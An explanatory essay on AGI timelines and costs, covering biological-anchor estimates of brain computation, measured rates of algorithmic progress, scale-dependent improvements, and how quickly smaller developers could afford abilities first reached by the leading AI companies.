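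Companies can also delay using new models. On 30 November Amodei published the second part of an essay on pacing AI development. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports his view that AI can't create its successor today but might soon be able to. Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable.

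A two-week wait is a noticeable share of the time between models, since Anthropic finished three between July and October. But its researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so they lose only two weeks of the new model's improvements. Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders can't check whether Anthropic follows the rule. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides which research counts.

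### From AI research to other kinds of work

Tadepalli objects to forecasts of TED-AI by the end of 2027 because a company could automate all of its AI research and still lack AGI. The AI Futures Model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as more AI research, so evidence that research is accelerating also moves its TED-AI forecast earlier. People who forecast later dates dispute that assumption, and METR's report gives them no new reason to accept it.

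In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the limit that Narayanan and Kapoor had illustrated with self-driving cars. Collecting data from real use takes time, and people may be unwilling to use a system while it still makes mistakes. Faster research by the developers doesn't reduce either problem.

Suppose building an AI able to manage a hospital takes four years of AI research, followed by four years of gathering data from hospitals. If automation makes the research ten times as fast, the total falls from eight years to about four years and five months. Making the research a thousand times as fast instead would save less than five more months. On these assumptions, gathering data takes up almost all of the remaining time.

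The usual reply is that automated researchers would look for methods that need less data. People learn to manage hospitals from far fewer examples than today's models would need, so such methods must be possible in some form. If the researchers found one that needed a tenth of the data, the four years in the hospitals would shrink to about five months, and the total to under a year. If they didn't, the company could have a superhuman AI researcher for years before it had AGI. METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear goals and quick feedback, so it doesn't show how hard such a method would be to find.

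## How much computation AGI needs and how fast its cost falls

Whether a small organisation could build AGI depends on how much computation the training takes, and on how quickly that amount falls once somebody has succeeded. Nobody has trained an AGI yet, so estimates of the amount often start from the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. Estimates of how quickly it will fall start from past AI models that later developers matched using less computation.

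### How much computation the brain does

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried to work out how many FLOP a second a computer would need to perform the brain's tasks. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One counts the signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for imitating the effect of each signal:

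- low estimate: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP a second
- high estimate: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP a second

Another method scales up from a part of the nervous system that engineers understand fairly well, such as the retina. A third uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP a second. The last method, based on how much information parts of the brain exchange, is the least developed.

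In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is enough to match a human brain. One H100 chip can do nearly that at its peak, and it rents for about $2 an hour. If the true figure is 10¹⁷, matching a brain takes about a hundred chips and $200 an hour, which is less than some lawyers charge. So the hardware to run an AGI could be cheap. But Carlsmith's estimate assumes that somebody already has the right software, and developers use training to find it.

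### From the brain to a date

Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his figures in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". Each anchor is a biological quantity that might indicate how much computation it would take to train an AI that can transform the economy.

The smallest anchor is the computation one brain does while growing up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP a second does 10²⁴ FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, the same computation costs about $1.4 million. DeepSeek used more than three times as much computation to train V3, which nobody considers AGI. Either a child learns much more per FLOP than today's AI models do, or the child is born with a great deal that evolved over earlier generations. The largest anchor allows for the second possibility by counting the computation in every nervous system over the history of animal life, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

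Cotra put most weight on anchors in between, which assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain that learns in the way today's networks do. The computation then depends on how many lessons the network needs and how long each one lasts:

- training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

Suppose the network uses 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and needs 10¹⁴ lessons, where a lesson is the time it acts before getting feedback on how well it did. Training takes 10²⁹ FLOP if each lesson lasts one second, and nearly 10³⁴ if each lasts a day. The length of a lesson therefore affects the total as much as the estimate of the brain's computation does, and nobody knows what length AGI requires.

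To get dates, Cotra projected how much money developers would spend on a training run, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how quickly better methods would reduce the amount needed. These projections gave the year in which each anchor would become affordable, and she weighted the anchors to turn those years into a probability distribution. Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate research would be enough.

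The table shows how the growth rate of effective compute affects such dates. It starts from the largest training runs of 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and assumes that the requirement is the compute AGI would need with 2025's methods. The faster rate is the thirteenfold annual growth that Kwa's figures imply.

| Computation needed | At 3-fold growth a year | At 13-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ FLOP (one-second lessons) | 5 years | 2 years |
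| 10³⁴ FLOP (day-long lessons) | 15 years | 7 years |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP (all of evolution) | 30 years | 13 years |

Over the next few years, a tenfold error in the estimate of the computation AGI needs moves the date by only eleven months at the faster growth rate and about two years at the slower one, though nobody expects growth to stay at either rate for decades.

### Why forecasters now use other methods

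The anchors span 17 powers of ten, and we can't tell from data which of them is right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can't use one to predict when the other will succeed. Similarly, an engineer in 1900 couldn't have worked out the date of the first aeroplane from knowing exactly how much energy a pigeon uses.

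Forecasters also have better evidence than they did in 2020, because AI now does enough useful work for them to extrapolate from measures of it, such as time horizons and coding uplift. The AI Futures Model, for example, still uses effective compute but doesn't derive the amount AGI needs from the brain. Byrnes still relies on the brain as evidence that AGI could run on modest hardware, but that evidence doesn't show when anyone will work out how.

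The rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for training remains central to both disputes. Cotra assumed they would halve it every two to three years, or cut it by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Ten years of research would cut it about 14-fold at that pace, but 59,000-fold at a factor of 3 a year.

### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by finding models of equal ability from different years and comparing the computation used to train them. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. They found that developers in 2019 could match AlexNet, a 2012 network, with 44 times less computation, which means the computation needed fell by a factor of 1.7 a year.

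The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published results on predicting text. They found that the computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 3 a year. In 2025 Ho and other researchers made a new estimate using the method behind the ECI and got a factor of about 6 a year. Later that year Aaron Scher, who works on AI governance, estimated a factor of 16 to 60 a year by measuring how soon a model trained with much less computation matched a score that a larger training run had reached first.

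| Estimate | What had to stay equal | Fall in computation per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Accuracy at recognising images | 1.7x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Accuracy at predicting text | About 3x |
| Ho and others, 2025 | Score across many benchmarks | About 6x |
| Scher | Benchmark scores of the first model and the cheapest later one | 16x to 60x |

The highest figures partly reflect which models Scher compared. The first developer to reach a score is often in a hurry and may use more computation than necessary, while the later model that uses the least comes from whichever developer was most careful. Comparing the two mixes progress over time with differences between developers. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 within six months using about a tenth of the computation. If that were the trend, the computation needed would fall more than a hundredfold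 a year. Later developers may also distil the leaders' models, in which case their own totals omit some of the computation behind their scores.

The high figures are still useful to a company that wants to know how soon it can match a rival's benchmark scores, because they reflect what followers have actually managed, including through distillation. But Scher's range is a poor guide to how quickly the leaders' own methods improve, or to what a follower could do if the leader kept its model private.

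All of these estimates may also be poor guides to progress after the first AGI, because they measure progress on abilities that already exist. Hernandez and Brown argue that efficiency may improve fastest before an ability first appears. Matching AlexNet with the methods of the 1990s might have taken an astronomical amount of computation, so most of the improvement may have come before it could be measured. If AGI follows the same pattern, the computation it needs could fall more slowly after the first success than earlier progress would suggest.

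### What OpenAI's data add

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave outsiders their first long record of pretraining from inside a leading company. It reports the "log-perplexity", or loss, of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. A model reads some text and gives a probability to each possible next token. For each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and average the results. Lower is better:

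- GPT-3.5: 0.99, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 37%
- GPT-4: 0.91, or 40%
- the model that began solving famous open problems in mathematics: 0.76, or 47%

In their METR paper *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

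We can't calculate a rate of algorithmic progress from this chart because OpenAI didn't publish how much computation each model used, so we can't separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and only a smaller part of it to AI automating the work.

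Even the size of the combined improvement is uncertain, because some code is unpredictable and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Suppose the part of the loss above this floor shrinks in proportion to effective compute raised to the power −0.05. Then going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes:

- if the floor is 0: (0.91 ÷ 0.76)²⁰ ≈ 37 times the effective compute
- if the floor is 0.5: (0.41 ÷ 0.26)²⁰ ≈ 9,000 times

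The sudden bend in the curve could be misleading as well. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. That change came well before 2026, so it can't explain the recent fall. Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had little test data.

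The data are more useful for explaining why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic with the company's own loss curve and pointed out that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
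|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Going from GPT-4o to o3 added 22 points of ability with almost no change in loss. Ho and colleagues' first estimate compares models that predict text equally well, so it would count this as practically no progress, whereas an estimate based on benchmark scores would count all of it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* also finds that open-weight models with the same loss still gained ability about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). So a factor of 3 a year is probably too low for ability as a whole, though some of the gain from reinforcement learning came from spending more on it rather than from better methods.

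According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. 10²⁶ FLOP is under five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a far weaker model from three years earlier, and costs about $140 million at the rental prices used above. If McCandlish is right, better methods and data account for much more of Claude's improvement than larger training runs do.

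### Improvements that need a large run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that some benefit more than others from better methods, a difference that a single rate of progress hides. Their study examined which inventions were responsible for the 22,000-fold improvement in language model efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

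The researchers trained a small modern model, then removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Removing most of them raised the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped, so together they gave a gain of only 7.9x, compared with the 21.7x predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Adding improvements that the researchers couldn't test, such as better tokenizers and data, still left the total below 100x.

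They then looked for gains that grow with the size of the run. The transformer replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. At a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer. At a higher level, it needed 29 times as much. Extending these curves to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of 3,360x:

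- switching from LSTMs to early transformers: 352x
- training smaller models on more text, after a 2022 finding that developers had been making models too large: 3.7x
- everything else: about 2.6x

The first two gains depend on scale and together make up 88% of the total, measured in doublings. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with more computing power more than it has helped smaller ones.

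Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from transformers with at most 29 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, so a small error in the slope of their curve would become a large error in the result. Ho and colleagues had also looked for gains that grow with scale and found that they contributed very little. However, their data came from many laboratories under varying conditions, and computing budgets rose over the same years as methods improved, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues' controlled experiments give better evidence for small models, but both groups rely on assumptions for large ones.

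A separate experiment also found that progress on small models has been slow. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's public training recipes with each year's public data from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44x, or 1.9x a year. Patel and Han warn that this may not hold for large models, which can learn from messy data that would overwhelm a small one. They also think the main benefit of better recipes was to make very large runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't measure.

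Some past progress may be irrelevant to smaller developers. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run, so progress measured against LSTMs appears to continue as runs get larger. But everyone already uses transformers, so this growing advantage doesn't make their next run cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues point out that progress can look exponential against one baseline and be zero against another. The cost of AGI will fall only if someone improves on the method that produced it.

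The other is that large developers may gain more from the same discovery. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case:

- usual assumption: capability = A × T
- extreme scale dependence: capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. In the extreme case, better methods help only developers with enough compute to use them. Suppose A is 1,000 for everyone, and T is 100 for one developer and 1,000 for another. On the usual assumption, the larger developer gets ten times the capability of the smaller one. In the extreme case, it gets a hundred times the capability, and the smaller developer gains nothing from further improvements in A.

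*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach and colleagues' finding but offers a less discouraging explanation for it. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because runs were getting larger. If computing budgets had stopped growing, they might have looked for and found methods that suit small runs.

The effect may also be modest over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model with the older methods, so it reports a gain of 3.3x. If it had tried the new methods at the old scale, the gain would have been 2.5x. Davidson thinks companies overstate their progress only slightly, because they measure it every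 few months and their runs don't grow much in that time. A follower whose budget doesn't grow would get the 2.5x gain.

### How soon a $10 billion model costs $10 million

If the final training run for the first AGI costs $10 billion, that would buy about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP at today's prices, roughly 14 times the largest runs of 2025. The table shows how long it would take before others could afford the same ability if only methods improve. Each entry is the logarithm of the required fall in cost divided by the logarithm of the factor by which cost falls each year. If cost falls by a factor of 3 each year, a thousandfold fall takes log 1,000 ÷ log 3 ≈ 6.3 years.

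| Annual fall in computation | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16x | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60x | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

A large bank could afford $1 billion, a well-funded start-up $100 million, and a rich university $10 million. At any of the rates above, a university could afford the same ability in under seven years. At the 1.9x a year that Patel and Han's small models imply, it would take eleven years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Even a $10 million run uses about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, several hundred thousand times as much as their experiments, so methods that need scale would mostly still work.

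A comparison of two models supports the lower half of the range. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 matched it, and in most respects surpassed it, 21 months later with 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is a sixfold fall, or 2.8x a year, and the true rate must be somewhat higher because V3 was the better model. For an AI that has to match the first AGI across all intellectual work, not only on the tests its developers aim at, four to six years therefore seems a more reasonable guess than two.

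If chips also deliver 35% more computation per dollar each year, which is close to the long-run trend, the cost falls by a factor of about 4 a year instead of 3, and the wait shortens from 6.3 years to 4.9. But rental prices can rise for a while, as Anthropic found when it had to buy capacity at short notice. If AI makes research on methods twice as fast, the cost falls by a factor of 9 a year from better methods alone, and $10 million is enough after 3.1 years.

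The table covers only the final run. If followers spend as small a share of their research computing on final runs as OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax did, a follower whose final run costs $10 million would spend $44 million to $104 million on computing in total. Followers also have to know the better methods. Ho and colleagues could study progress in language models because laboratories published their results. The leaders now publish much less, so whoever builds the first AGI might keep making it cheaper without anyone else finding out how.

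### Cheaper for everyone, including the leaders

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue that falling costs have two effects at once. The "access effect" is that more organisations can afford a given level of ability. The "performance effect" is that every organisation can reach a higher level with the money it already spends. Since the leaders spend the most, they can keep their advantage by reaching new abilities first while older ones spread.

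Suppose a leader spends $10 billion on each training run, a follower spends $100 million, and methods improve threefold a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level in 4.2 years, but by then the leader's effective compute has also grown a hundredfold, so the follower is still 4.2 years behind. If the leader also triples its spending every year, the follower's lag grows to 5.2 years after one year and 6.2 years after two.

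How much a constant lag matters depends on what people want the AI for. A hospital that needs an AI to read scans as well as a radiologist can use the cheap version once it exists, whatever the leaders have by then. A hedge fund has to outperform rival funds, so an ability the leaders have had for four years may be worth nothing to it. The access effect is what matters for who can build AGI, because AGI is a fixed standard. The performance effect may matter more for who would have power in a world with AGI.

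Pilz and colleagues also consider what happens if extra performance eventually brings diminishing returns. If an AI ten times as capable is hardly more useful, followers can nearly match the leader's usefulness even though their AI remains less capable. Most chess players, for example, can't tell the strongest program from one that is merely far better than any human. In scientific research, however, extra performance might always remain valuable.

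The lag gives everyone else some warning of dangerous abilities. If the largest developers are the first to find that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, governments have time to prepare before smaller developers can afford to train a model with the same ability. On the figures above, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would take a few years to catch up, unless someone steals or publishes the model first.

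### When AGI arrives affects who can build it

The cost of computation affects both when AGI arrives and who can build it. If AGI arrives around 2028 with current methods, it will be because the largest budgets have only just become large enough. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would then have to wait another 2.6 years if the cost falls sixfold a year, or 4.2 years if it falls threefold. Someone who expects AGI within two years and also expects a small developer to build it first therefore needs to believe that a cheap new method is about to appear.

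The later AGI arrives, the more time computing costs have to fall. Even if methods stopped improving, computation that costs $10 billion in 2028 would cost about $60 million by 2045 if the amount a dollar buys kept growing by 35% a year. Whether this helps small developers depends on why AGI is late. If researchers lacked an idea, the necessary computing power may have been affordable for years by the time someone thinks of it. If current methods work but need a million times as much computation, only the very largest organisations or a group of governments might be able to pay for the first AGI.

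| How AGI arrives | Who could plausibly be first | When a developer with 1% of the first one's budget could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2028, with current methods | A few companies with the largest budgets | In roughly three to four years, if the methods spread |
| Around 2045, after much larger training runs | One or two giant companies, or a group of states | Several years later, or longer if methods have stopped improving |
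| Around 2045, after a missing idea | Many organisations, including some small ones | Soon after the idea becomes public |
| Within a few years, through a method that needs little computation | A small team or a large laboratory | Soon after the idea becomes public |

News about timelines should therefore change people's views about who will build AGI. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods will produce AGI by 2032. She is 95% sure that one of the largest developers will be first if that happens, and 70% sure if it doesn't, so her overall probability for the large developers is 82.5%. If METR's report persuades her to raise the chance of AGI by 2032 with current methods to 80%, her overall probability rises to 90%, even though she learned nothing new about costs from the report.
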